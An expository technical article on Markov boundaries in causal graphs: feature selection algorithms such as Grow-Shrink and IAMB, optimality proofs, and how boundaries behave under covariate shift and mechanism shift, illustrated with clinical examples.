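# Markov boundaries as a guide to which features a model should rely on under distribution shift

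## Conditional independence, causal graphs and the Markov boundary

The Markov boundary of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that makes all the rest redundant for predicting it. This makes it useful for building a predictive model from a wide table, since it picks out the columns that carry information of their own. Under fairly standard assumptions, the boundary consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. This connection to causation makes it a candidate guide to which features a model should rely on under distribution shift, when new data differ from the training data.

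*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that wants to diagnose lung cancer from whether a patient has chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and also of heart disease, which is why doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, but the hospital's records do not show who smokes. An aspirin prescription is therefore evidence of smoking, and so of cancer. The strength of that evidence depends on the prescribing policy, which differs between hospitals.

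Leaving chest pain aside, suppose that at each of two hospitals 30% of patients smoke, and 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. The hospitals differ only in how often they give aspirin. The first gives it to 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, so 8% of its aspirin takers have lung cancer, against 1.8% of its other patients, and a model that uses this difference predicts well there. The second gives aspirin to 30% of each group, so the rate is 3.7% with or without aspirin. The same model would predict more than twice the true risk for patients who take aspirin and about half the true risk for those who do not.

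*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) traces failures of this kind to the beginnings of medical AI. In 1961, Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on outside data. Researchers who followed up with data from three sites had the same problem and attributed it to differences in conditional probabilities. The paper also lists causes other than distribution shift, including overfitting, information that leaks into the training data, and hospitals that define the same variable differently.

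### Conditional independence and causal graphs

Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once one knows C, A adds no information about B. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, write the condition as

P(a, b | c) = P(a | c) × P(b | c)

for all values a and b and every value c that can occur. Equivalently, P(a | b, c) = P(a | c) wherever b and c can occur together. The usual shorthand is A ⊥ B | C. Each letter may stand for a whole set of variables, and with C empty the condition reduces to ordinary independence.

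Which conditional independences to expect depends on how the data come about. A structural causal model describes this with one equation per variable,

V = f(parents of V, noise),

where the parents of V are its direct causes and the noise terms are independent of one another. An arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a directed graph, and the theory here assumes that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The joint probability of all the variables is then a product with one factor, P(v | parents of v), for each variable. Each factor describes a mechanism, meaning the way in which one variable responds to its direct causes.

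LUCAS, an artificial lung cancer network described in *LUCAS and LUCAP*, is a convenient example because its designers published every probability in it. Anxiety and peer pressure lead to smoking, and smoking stains the fingers yellow. Smoking and a genetic factor cause lung cancer. Lung cancer and allergy cause coughing, and lung cancer and coughing cause fatigue. The genetic factor also causes attention disorder, which together with fatigue causes car accidents. An eleventh feature, birth on an even day, is unconnected to the other variables. The designers made up the probabilities (about 74% of the simulated patients have lung cancer), but they are adequate for example calculations.

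Two variables can be associated through any path of arrows between them, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of the path may block the association or create one, depending on how the arrows meet at that variable.

In a chain, A → B → C, A influences C through B. In LUCAS, peer pressure leads to smoking and smoking leads to lung cancer, so 79% of people under peer pressure have lung cancer, compared with 71% of the others. Conditioning on smoking blocks this path, so among smokers the rate is 86% with or without peer pressure.

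In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. In LUCAS, smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. Yellow fingers do not cause cancer, but 83% of patients with yellow fingers have lung cancer, compared with 42% of those without. Here too, the difference disappears among smokers, 86% of whom have lung cancer whatever the colour of their fingers.

In a collider, A → B ← C, B is a common effect of A and C, and conditioning on B opens the path between them rather than blocking it. For example, a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. Across all cars, the state of the battery is independent of the fuel level. But if a car has failed to start, learning that its tank is full makes a flat battery much more likely. Conditioning on an effect of B, such as the driver's late arrival at work, also opens the path.

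Pearl and colleagues combine these cases in a single criterion, d-separation. A set Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between A and B, then Z d-separates them, and A ⊥ B | Z holds in every distribution that the graph can generate.

The reverse inference, from independence in the data to separation in the graph, needs an assumption. Faithfulness is the assumption that every conditional independence in the data is one the causal graph implies. It can fail when influences cancel out. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, give a small case:

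Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + X₁ + ε′,

with both noise terms standard normal. X₁ is a direct cause of Y. Someone who knows X₁ and X₂ has two equally noisy estimates of Y, namely X₁ and X₂ − X₁. The best guess is their average, X₂/2, in which X₁ no longer appears. So Y ⊥ X₁ | X₂, although an arrow runs from X₁ to Y.

### The Markov blanket and the Markov boundary

Judea Pearl introduced the terms Markov blanket and Markov boundary in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). A Markov blanket of a target is any set of features given which the target is independent of all the remaining features. The full set of features is trivially a blanket, and adding features to a blanket always gives another blanket. A Markov boundary is a blanket that stops being one if any feature is removed. Many authors, including Zhu and Zhu, use "Markov blanket" for this minimal set.

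The product form of the joint probability shows which features matter. Fix the values of all the features and ask how probable each value t of the target is. Every factor that does not contain t is then a constant and drops out, which leaves

P(t | all features) ∝ P(t | parents of the target) × ∏ P(c | parents of c),

where the product runs over the children c of the target, its direct effects. The right-hand side contains the target's parents, its children, and the other parents of those children, which the literature calls spouses. No other feature appears in it, so no other feature can make a difference once these are known. Parents, children and spouses therefore always form a blanket.

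Pearl and colleagues note that this blanket of parents, children and spouses need not be minimal. Under faithfulness it is, so no member can be removed. A single arrow joins the target to each parent and each child, with no variable in between to block it, so they stay dependent whatever else one conditions on. A spouse stays dependent on the target because the conditioning set includes their common child, which is a collider. Faithfulness fails in Zhu and Zhu's example, where the boundary of Y is X₂ alone and excludes the direct cause.

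In *Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries*, Peña, Nilsson and colleagues (2006) state the theorem in this form and add that the boundary is at least unique under a weaker condition, which is that every combination of values has positive probability. Without that condition, a target can have several boundaries. For example, if a table lists the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, either column can replace the other.

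The boundary of lung cancer in LUCAS has five of the eleven features: smoking, the genetic factor, coughing, fatigue and allergy. Allergy, the spouse, has no association with lung cancer on its own, but it becomes informative once coughing is known. For a non-smoker without the genetic factor, the probability of lung cancer is 23%, with or without an allergy. If the patient coughs, the probability rises to 63% without an allergy but only to 32% with one, since the allergy already accounts for the cough. A model with access to the cough but not to the allergy has to give both coughing patients the same probability.

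All this assumes that any common cause of two or more variables in the table is itself in the table, a requirement that Yu, Guo and colleagues (2019) call causal sufficiency in *Causality-based Feature Selection*. According to *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026), when common causes are missing, the boundary also includes the variables that hidden common causes link to the target or its children, directly or through a chain of such links, and the parents of those variables. In the opening example, aspirin is in the boundary both because it is a spouse of lung cancer through chest pain and because unrecorded smoking links it to lung cancer.

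The Markov boundary matters for prediction because of a theorem that no smaller set of variables can predict as well. Algorithms such as those of Peña and colleagues search for the boundary in data by testing for conditional independence.

### Environments and kinds of shift

An environment, or domain, is a setting with its own joint distribution of features and target, such as a hospital, a state or a year. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the features that leaves the distribution of the target given all features unchanged. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and applied to an older population. It contrasts covariate shift with concept shift, where the distribution of the target given the features changes, and with label shift, where a disease becomes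 more or less common but its symptoms stay the same.

Those definitions concern only probabilities. A mechanism shift is a change in how a variable arises from its direct causes, which changes its factor P(v | parents of v). Many authors call this an intervention on the variable. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes it from a change in a variable with no causes in the graph, which spreads to other variables through unchanged mechanisms.

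The formula for P(t | all features) shows where the two vocabularies overlap. It contains only the mechanisms of the target and its children. If people start to smoke less, the distribution of the features changes but the formula does not, which is covariate shift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) likewise associates covariate shift with interventions on upstream variables. If lung cancer starts to cause less coughing, perhaps because patients now get an effective cough medicine, the formula changes.

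Missing variables can change how a model's predictions respond to a new policy. If the hospital records smoking, the policy for prescribing aspirin does not appear in the formula, and a new policy amounts to covariate shift. If the hospital does not record smoking, any prediction has to average over smokers and non-smokers with weights that depend on the policy, so a new policy changes the probability of cancer given the recorded features. Butler and colleagues describe a parallel case with donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A prescription is a strong sign of imminent severe dementia in a clinic that reserves the drug for patients with advanced symptoms, but a much weaker sign in a clinic that prescribes it early.

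The remedy depends on the kind of shift. A standard correction for covariate shift gives more weight to training cases that resemble the patients at the new site. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* reports a test of this correction on real hospital records. Models generally performed worse at sites other than the one where they were trained, and the distribution of input features differed between sites, but reweighting brought little improvement. This would be expected if mechanisms or unrecorded causes also differed, but it doesn't prove that they did, because reweighting also works badly when two sites have few comparable patients.

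A drastic enough intervention also changes the boundary. In one variant of LUCAS, an outside agent sets smoking, yellow fingers, fatigue and attention disorder to chosen values in the test data, which cuts the arrows into them. Fatigue then no longer depends on lung cancer and drops out of the boundary. In another variant, the agent sets every variable except the target, which leaves only the target's direct causes, smoking and the genetic factor, in the boundary.

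### Three questions about a feature

Discussions of "important" features often confuse which features carry information about the target, which features a trained model uses, and which features it should use. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several senses of importance by defining what makes a feature irrelevant in each. Two of these definitions fit the first two questions well. The first depends only on the data distribution, and says that a feature carries no information of its own if it is conditionally independent of the target given all the other features. The second depends only on the model, and says that the model does not use a feature if changing that feature while holding the others fixed never changes the output.

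The features a model uses may not be the ones that carry information about the target. In LUCAS, yellow fingers carry no further information about lung cancer once smoking is known, but a model fitted to a small sample may still put some weight on them because they so often occur with smoking. The same model may overlook allergy, which does carry information. Raskutti and colleagues treat causal influence as another kind of relevance, separate from both. Coughing, for example, is highly informative about lung cancer, but suppressing the cough does not affect the tumour.

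Which features a model should use depends on where it will operate. At a hospital with a fixed prescribing policy, leaving out aspirin as a feature would make diagnoses less accurate for no benefit. But a developer who plans to supply many hospitals has good reason to leave it out. Lasko and colleagues warn that removing any non-redundant information can be expected to lower accuracy, and that unstable patterns may be nearly everywhere in clinical data. They also point out that human experts rely on such patterns, as when a radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why.

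When every combination of values has positive probability, the Markov boundary of the target is the set of features that each still carry information about the target given all the others. Its definition doesn't involve a model, so it can't be used to tell which features a particular model uses.

It is much less clear whether the boundary also identifies the features a model should use. Yu and colleagues argue that causal relationships persist across settings. In their example, smokers now hide the stains on their fingers, so a model that relied on stained fingers would go wrong, while one that relied on smoking would not. The boundary works in this case because it contains smoking and excludes yellow fingers. But it also contains symptoms, whose mechanisms may change, and in the opening example it contains aspirin, the misleading feature. The results on the boundary's value for prediction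 in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) assume that the same graph governs training and test data. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) proposes another set, the stable blanket, for environments that differ.

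## Proofs about the boundary when the distribution stays the same

If training and test data come from the same distribution, no set of features predicts a target better than its Markov boundary, and any set that predicts equally well must contain the boundary. Wan and colleagues prove this for predictions scored by squared error.

An example with five variables is small enough to check by hand. The target T is the severity of an infection. Infection causes fever (F) and coughing (C), allergy (A) also causes coughing, and patients with more fever and coughing take more days off work (W):

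F = T + ε₁

C = T + A + ε₂

W = F + C + ε₃

Each variable is a score with mean zero. T, A and the three noise terms are independent and normal. T and A have variance 1, and each noise term has variance 2. The boundary of T consists of its children, fever and coughing, and its spouse, allergy. Days off work add no information about T once fever and coughing are known.

### The optimality theorem

For any set of features S, let

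R*(S) = E[(T − E[T | S])²].

This is the lowest expected squared error that any prediction from S can achieve, because the best prediction is the average of T among cases with the same values of S. A set loses no predictive information if its R* is as low as that of all the features together. Wan and colleagues call such a set Bayes sufficient. Their theorem states that the boundary is Bayes sufficient and that every Bayes sufficient set contains it. They make four assumptions:

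- An acyclic causal graph over the target and the features generates the data, and the distribution is faithful to it.
- Every combination of feature values is possible, so fixing some features never restricts the range of the others.
- The same graph governs the training data and the test data.
- Each member of the boundary affects the average of the target, at least for some values of the other members.

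The proof has three steps.

1. Given the boundary B, the target is independent of all the other features, so E[T | all features] = E[T | B]. The two predictions are identical, and B is Bayes sufficient.
2. The error of this best prediction, T − E[T | B], is uncorrelated with every function of the features. For any other set S, the cross term therefore vanishes when one expands the square, which leaves R*(S) = R*(B) + E[(E[T | B] − E[T | S])²]. So S is Bayes sufficient only if its predictions always agree with those of B.
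3. Suppose that S is Bayes sufficient but leaves out a member X of the boundary. Then one can compute E[T | B] without knowing X. But X can still take any value in its range while the features in S stay fixed, so E[T | B] cannot depend on X at all. That contradicts the fourth assumption, so S cannot leave out any member.

In the example, the best prediction of T is (F + C − A)/4, with an expected squared error of 0.5. Leaving out allergy raises the error to 0.545, and leaving out either fever or coughing raises it to 0.667. Adding days off work to the boundary leaves the error at 0.5.

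The fourth assumption excludes features that affect only how widely the target varies. These features belong to the boundary because they change the target's distribution, but they don't help predict its average. The third assumption is weaker than it may look. If infections started to cause twice as much fever, the graph and the boundary would stay the same, but (F + C − A)/4 would no longer be the best prediction.

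Wan and colleagues draw the corollary that the full set of features is also Bayes sufficient. With unlimited data from an unchanging distribution, a model that uses every feature therefore predicts exactly as well as one that uses only the boundary. Apart from saving the cost of collecting the extra features, using only the boundary can help only when data are limited or the distribution shifts.

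The finite-sample case is easiest to see in ordinary least squares. Suppose that the features are normal, the true relationship is linear with noise variance σ², and n cases are available for training. Wan and colleagues show that a Bayes sufficient set of p features then has an expected squared error of

R*(B) + σ² p / (n − p − 1).

The second term is the error added by estimating p coefficients from limited data. With 1,000 cases, it equals 67% of the noise variance for a table of 400 features but only 2% for a boundary of 20. With 100,000 cases, the figures fall to 0.4% and 0.02%, so the boundary's advantage almost disappears. The formula is exact only for least squares in this setting, and simulations are needed to estimate how much other learners gain.

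The same calculation shows that leaving out a member of the boundary is usually worse than including a redundant feature. In the example, including days off work adds about 0.0005 to the expected error with a sample of 1,000 patients, and less with a larger sample. Leaving out allergy adds 0.045 regardless of sample size.

### Strong relevance

The idea of selecting features by their Markov boundary goes back to Koller and Sahami's *Toward Optimal Feature Selection* (1996). Their algorithm was a heuristic and was not guaranteed to find the boundary. The user chose how many features to keep and how many to condition on at a time.

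Around the same time, Kohavi and John sorted features into three classes of relevance in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*. A feature is strongly relevant if it carries information about the target given all the other features. It is weakly relevant if it carries none given all the others but some given a subset of them. Otherwise it is irrelevant. For lung cancer in the LUCAS network, smoking is strongly relevant, yellow fingers are weakly relevant, and birth on an even day is irrelevant.

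Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003), in *Towards Principled Feature Selection*, showed that, under faithfulness, the strongly relevant features are exactly the members of the Markov boundary. Even without faithfulness, a strongly relevant feature must belong to every Markov blanket. This is because the target is independent of any feature outside a blanket given the blanket, and remains independent of it given all the other features. With faithfulness, every member of the boundary is also strongly relevant.

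The same authors also asked when the boundary is the best set of features to select. *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* (Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues, 2010) summarises the answer as two conditions. The learner must be able to represent the distribution of the target given the boundary, and the loss function must reward getting that whole distribution right with as few variables as possible.

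Both conditions can fail in simple cases. Suppose X is symmetric around zero, T is X² plus noise, and the table also contains Z, a slightly noisy measurement of X². The boundary of T is X alone. But X is useless to a linear model, because x and −x have the same effect on T, while Z lets the model predict T well. The condition on the loss function can fail when a program is scored only on whether it names the more likely outcome. A test result that raises the probability of a disease from 10% to 30% belongs to the boundary, but it doesn't change that program's answer. Tsamardinos and Aliferis concluded that no definition of relevance can identify the best features for every learner and every measure of performance.

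### Finding the boundary by growing and shrinking

Grow-Shrink was the first algorithm proven to find the boundary. Margaritis and Thrun introduced it in *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods* as a step towards learning whole causal graphs. The algorithm starts from an empty set and adds any feature that depends on the target given the features already in the set. When no such feature remains, it goes through the set and removes any feature that is independent of the target given the rest.

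Grow-Shrink usually considers features in order of how strongly each is associated with the target on its own. This puts spouses near the end, since they may have no such association. Redundant features can enter before them and make later tests less reliable. Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003), in *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery*, proposed IAMB (Incremental Association Markov Blanket), which recalculates every association after each addition and then picks the strongest candidate.

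They measured association by mutual information. For normal variables, this gives the same ranking as the size of the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after one adjusts for the features already in the set. For infection severity, the growing phase runs as follows when every test gives the right answer:

| Features already in the set | Fever | Coughing | Allergy | Days off work | Test that admits the next feature |
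|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | T ⊥ W fails, so W enters |
| W | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.24 | – | T ⊥ F given W fails, so F enters |
| W, F | – | 0.27 | −0.17 | – | T ⊥ C given W and F fails, so C enters |
| W, F, C | – | – | −0.29 | – | T ⊥ A given W, F and C fails, so A enters |

Days off work enter the set first because they combine the evidence from fever and coughing. Allergy is initially uncorrelated with the infection, but becomes correlated with it once days off work are in the set, because they are an effect of coughing, the collider between infection and allergy.

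The shrinking phase makes four more tests:

- T ⊥ W given F, C and A holds, so days off work leave the set.
- T ⊥ F given C and A fails, with a partial correlation of 0.50, so fever stays.
- T ⊥ C given F and A fails, also at 0.50, so coughing stays.
- T ⊥ A given F and C fails, at −0.29, so allergy stays.

The output is fever, coughing and allergy, which is the true boundary.

Tsamardinos and Aliferis sketch a proof that this always works if the distribution is faithful and every test is correct. They assume that each member of the boundary depends on the target whatever else is in the set. That is true of parents and children but not of spouses, as the zero for allergy shows, though it is easy to repair the proof. The growing phase cannot stop while a parent or child is missing, because that feature would still depend on the target. Once all the children are in the set, any missing spouse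 also depends on the target, so it has to enter. The shrinking phase then removes the features outside the boundary, because each is independent of the target given any set that contains the boundary.

One wrong test can change the result considerably. Suppose the test of coughing given days off work and fever misses the dependence. With a partial correlation of 0.27 and 50 patients, a test at the 5% level misses it about half the time. Peña, Björkegren and Tegnér give a version of IAMB in *Scalable, Efficient and Correct Learning of Markov Boundaries under the Faithfulness Assumption* whose growing phase ends when the best remaining candidate is not added, so the algorithm never tests allergy. The shrinking phase then keeps both days off work and fever, because each is still informative given the other.

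The output is now days off work and fever. It leaves out two members of the boundary and includes days off work, which is not a member. The expected squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.588 even without a distribution shift. Worse, days off work depend on sick-leave rules, so the model could predict poorly at a company with different rules, while a model based on the true boundary would be unaffected. Grow-Shrink might recover from the same mistake, because it would go on to test allergy and, after adding it, test coughing again.

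A mistake in the shrinking phase can be much less serious. If the test of days off work wrongly finds a dependence, the output keeps one redundant feature but is still a Markov blanket.

Even with perfect tests, both algorithms can fail if faithfulness does not hold. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and T is 1 if exactly one of them lands heads. The pair of coins is the unique boundary of T, but T is independent of each coin alone, so both algorithms stop before they add anything. Tsamardinos and Aliferis used this case to correct Margaritis and Thrun, who had claimed that Grow-Shrink needs only a unique boundary. In *Toward Provably Correct Feature Selection in Arbitrary Domains*, Margaritis later developed an exact algorithm that can find features that are informative only in combination.

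IAMB also has to condition on the whole boundary at once, so the sample it needs grows exponentially with the size of the boundary, as Peña and colleagues point out. They describe a common rule that a test needs at least five cases per degree of freedom. By that rule, if all the variables are binary, conditioning on ten of them takes about 5,000 cases, and conditioning on twenty takes over five million.

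Other algorithms use smaller conditioning sets by looking for the parents and children before the spouses. Peña and colleagues found errors in the published proof for one of these, MMMB. The proof assumed that some subset of the target's parents and children always separates it from any other feature. Suppose the target T causes Q, Q causes X, and Z causes both Q and X. T's only neighbour is Q. Without conditioning on Q, the chain from T to X is open, but conditioning on Q opens the path through Z. Separating T from X requires conditioning on both Q and Z, and Z is not a neighbour of T. Peña and colleagues' own algorithm avoids the problem by accepting X as a neighbour of T only if a search starting from X also finds T.

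### When a target has several boundaries

The optimality theorem assumes that every combination of feature values is possible. If two columns are exact copies, or if each is an invertible function of the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, most combinations are impossible. Step 3 of the proof then fails because fixing one column also fixes the other. Adding a second fever column F′ to the example gives two boundaries, {F, C, A} and {F′, C, A}. If ten members of a boundary each had a copy, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boundaries.

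Neither copy is strongly relevant, since neither adds anything given the other. A procedure that keeps only strongly relevant features would therefore drop both and lose the information about fever. Pellet and Elisseeff (2008), in *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, note that without faithfulness there may be no strongly relevant features, even when weakly relevant ones exist.

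The condition that copies violate is the intersection property. For any sets of features X, Y and Z, it says that

if T ⊥ X | Y, Z and T ⊥ Y | X, Z, then T ⊥ (X, Y) | Z.

If X is redundant given Y, and Y is redundant given X, then both are redundant together. The property holds when every combination of values is possible. Under the two premises, with Z fixed, changing X alone does not alter the distribution of T, and neither does changing Y alone. Changing X and then Y leads from any pair of values (x, y) to any other pair (x′, y′), so the distribution of T is the same for every pair. With copies, this argument fails because the intermediate pair (x′, y) never occurs.

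If the intersection property holds, the boundary is unique. Suppose M₁ and M₂ are both boundaries. Let Z be the features they share, X those only in M₁, and Y those only in M₂. Since M₂ is a blanket, T ⊥ X | Y, Z, and since M₁ is a blanket, T ⊥ Y | X, Z. The intersection property then gives T ⊥ (X, Y) | Z, so Z is a blanket. But no proper subset of a boundary is a blanket, so M₁ and M₂ both equal Z.

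Several boundaries can exist even when no feature determines another. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) gives an example with three genes in which {A, C} and {B, C} are both boundaries of a disease, although only A is a cause. A simpler version with two genes shows how. Gene A has activity level 0, 1 or 2, and the risk of disease depends only on whether the level is 0. Gene A also regulates gene B, which has level 0 whenever A does and otherwise has level 1 or 2 at random. Neither gene's level determines the other's, but either is enough to tell whether A is at 0. So {A} and {B} are both boundaries of the disease.

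Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, say that distributions with several boundaries are common in practice. The TIE* algorithms they describe find one boundary, remove some of its members from the data and search again. If the new set predicts the target as well as the original boundary, TIE* reports it as another boundary and continues. Statnikov and Aliferis found that TIE* recovered all 72 boundaries of an artificial distribution. They also ran it on simulated data that imitated real gene measurements. The number of equally predictive sets that did not contain one another fell as the sample grew, but it stayed between 53 and 279 for samples of 4,500 or more. This suggests that small samples are only part of the reason so many sets predict equally well.

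Near-copies cause much the same problem in practice, even though the boundary is then unique. Suppose F′ measures F with an error of variance 0.01. Only F belongs to the boundary, but ignoring the other columns, its partial correlation with T given F′ is 0.04. Detecting this correlation with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 4,700 patients. With fewer, an algorithm could easily choose F′ instead of F.

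Boundaries that are equally good in training can perform very differently after a shift. In the example with two genes, suppose half of patients have gene A at level 0, and the risk of disease is 5% for them and 40% for everyone else. Models based on either gene make identical predictions. At a new clinic, all patients take a drug that switches off gene B but has no effect on gene A or on the disease. The model based on gene B now predicts a 5% risk for everyone, although 22.5% of patients have the disease. The model based on gene A is as accurate as before.

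No amount of data from the original distribution could have shown which model to prefer. *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults*, which faced this problem with data from real patients, treated the features common to all the boundaries as the most plausible causes and the others as a mixture of causes and non-causes. That rule would not help in the example with two genes, because the boundaries have no feature in common. IAMB would return only one of the boundaries, and since the two genes are tied, the choice could depend on which gene's column came first in the table.

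## Proofs about the boundary when the distribution changes

A boundary can be unstable in two ways when the distribution changes. Its membership can change, so that a feature that used to carry information of its own becomes redundant, or the reverse. Or its members can stay the same while the target's distribution given them changes, so that a model has the right features but the wrong weights. The second matters more for a model already in use, because the model's predictions are still correct if the target's distribution given the chosen features stays the same, even if some other feature has become informative.

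If the table contains every common cause of its variables, the target's distribution given its Markov boundary can change only when the mechanism of the target or of one of its children changes. Unless stated otherwise, the results below on causal graphs assume that the table contains all these common causes.

### Covariate shift

In *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) identify the optimal features to use under covariate shift. They assume that every combination of feature values is possible in both the training and test data, and that the learner can approximate any relationship. If the performance measure rewards getting the target's whole distribution right, a set of features is optimal on the test data exactly when it is a Markov blanket in the training data, and the smallest such set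 is the Markov boundary.

The main step is short. If S is a blanket, then

P_test(y | all features) = P_train(y | all features) = P_train(y | S).

The first equality holds by the definition of covariate shift, and the second by the definition of a blanket. The assumption about possible combinations matters because training data contain no information about combinations that never occur in them.

*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses a test scenario in which a large shift changes the inputs, but only through mechanisms outside the Markov boundary.

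An optimal model can still become less accurate. Suppose the hospital in the opening example records smoking, and leave chest pain aside again. The risk of lung cancer is 10% for smokers and 1% for non-smokers at every hospital. A model that predicts these risks has an expected squared error of 0.034 where 30% of patients smoke, but 0.058 where 60% do, because outcomes are less certain for smokers.

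Squared error rewards only getting the average right, and for that purpose the boundary can be larger than necessary. Xu and colleagues define a stable variable set as any set S for which

E[Y | S] = E[Y | all features].

Wan and colleagues call this condition Bayes sufficiency. If every combination of feature values is possible, exactly one smallest set of features satisfies it. Xu and colleagues call this set the minimal stable variable set and prove that it is always a subset of the Markov boundary.

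The Markov boundary and the minimal stable variable set differ when a feature affects only how widely the target varies. Suppose Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 if X₂ = 0 and 3 if X₂ = 1. The Markov boundary is {X₁, X₂}, but the minimal stable variable set is {X₁} because X₂ does not help predict the average of Y.

Leaving out X₂ is a problem if someone needs to know how uncertain a prediction is. If both values of X₂ are equally common in training, an interval of ±4.9 around the best prediction contains the target 95% of the time. At a site where X₂ is almost always 1, the same interval contains it only about 90% of the time.

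For a binary target, the minimal stable variable set and the boundary are the same, because the average of a 0/1 variable is the probability that it is 1, which determines its whole distribution. This conflicts with Xu and colleagues' claim that the minimal set also has an advantage in binary classification.

With limited data, redundant features can do much more harm after a covariate shift than before it. Suppose Y = X₁ + noise, and a redundant feature X₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with X₁ in training. X₁, X₂ and the noise each have variance 1. With 1,000 cases, least squares can easily overestimate the effect of one feature and underestimate that of the other. These errors nearly cancel while the two features move together, and they add about 0.002 to the expected squared error. If the features are uncorrelated at a new site, the errors no longer cancel and add about 0.10. In a model that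 uses only X₁, estimation error adds 0.001 at both sites.

The algorithms that Xu and colleagues analyse are designed to remove such correlations by reweighting the training data. They give each case a weight that depends only on its features, and choose the weights to make the features independent of one another. They then fit a weighted linear regression and keep the features with non-zero coefficients.

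A feature outside the minimal stable variable set gets a coefficient of zero, because in the weighted data it is independent of everything that determines the target's average. This is true even if the relationship is not linear. A feature inside the set gets a non-zero coefficient under some choices of weights but not necessarily all. For example, if Y = X² + noise, X gets a coefficient of zero under weights that make its distribution symmetric around zero.

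These results assume unlimited data and perfect weights. In practice the weights are approximate, and one of the algorithms only reduces the covariance between each pair of features, which does not guarantee that the features are independent.

### A shifted child

A shift in the mechanism of a child is more serious. Pfister and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, use a small linear model to show this, and the following example is adapted from theirs. Y is a patient's blood sugar, X₁ is the amount of sugar in the patient's diet, and X₂ and X₃ are readings from two meters:

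Y = X₁ + ε

X₂ = Y + I + ε₂

X₃ = Y + ε₃

X₁ and the three noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The first meter's calibration error, I, is not recorded in the table. It is 0 in the training data and c at the clinic where the model will be used.

The boundary of Y consists of all three features. In training, each of them is an estimate of Y with an independent error of variance 1, so the best prediction is their average, (X₁ + X₂ + X₃)/3, with an expected squared error of 1/3. At the new clinic, the first meter reads c too high, which raises the prediction by c/3. The expected squared error is then

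1/3 + c²/9.

A model that uses only diet and the second meter predicts (X₁ + X₃)/2. Its error is 1/2 at both clinics. A model that uses diet alone has an error of 1 at both.

The full boundary is therefore the best choice if the first meter is only slightly off. It becomes worse than {X₁, X₃} once |c| exceeds √1.5, or about 1.22, and worse than diet alone once |c| exceeds √6, or about 2.45.

The boundary does not change. At the new clinic, the best prediction is (X₁ + X₂ − c + X₃)/3, which still uses all three features and again has an error of 1/3. Someone who searched for the boundary separately at each clinic would find the same three features and could wrongly conclude that the model was safe to transfer.

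This problem cannot arise if the target has no children. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection*, point out that the boundary then consists only of direct causes, and that this is often clear from the order of events. In their example, the features are 90 days of measurements from a computer's hard disk, and the target is whether the disk has failed at the end of the 90 days. A later failure cannot cause earlier measurements. But the argument assumes that there are no hidden common causes. If unrecorded wear causes both read errors and failure, read errors can be in the boundary without causing the failure.

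### The stable blanket

In the example, {X₁, X₃} is the stable blanket of Y. Pfister and colleagues define this set for any causal graph. They represent each source of change as an unobserved variable I, with arrows into the features that it shifts directly. They assume that no such arrow goes into the target and that the graph itself stays the same in every environment. One can then find the stable blanket in three steps:

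1. Identify the children of the target that a source of change shifts directly.
2. Remove these children and all their descendants from the table.
3. Find the boundary of the target among the features that remain.

The descendants must be removed because the shift affects them too. In the infection example from the previous section, suppose a new cough medicine changes how much patients with a given infection cough. Coughing is then removed from the table, along with days off work, which depend on coughing. Allergy stays in the table but is not in the new boundary, because it was informative only in combination with coughing. The stable blanket is therefore fever alone, with an expected squared error of 0.667, compared with 0.5 for the full boundary before the change.

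Pfister and colleagues prove that the target's average given the stable blanket is the same in every environment, and that no other set of features with this property predicts the target with lower squared error.

**The stable blanket blocks every path from a source of change to the target.** There are three ways for a path to reach the target:

- Through a parent of the target. The parent is in the stable blanket and blocks the path.
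- Through a child that remains in the table. If the path runs along an arrow out of that child, the child itself blocks it. If it runs along an arrow into the child, it comes from another parent of the child, and that parent is in the stable blanket and blocks it. It cannot come directly from a source of change, because step 2 would have removed the child.
- Through a child that step 2 removed. A source of change has only outgoing arrows, so the path must contain a collider, either at the child or further downstream. Neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in the stable blanket, so the path stays blocked.

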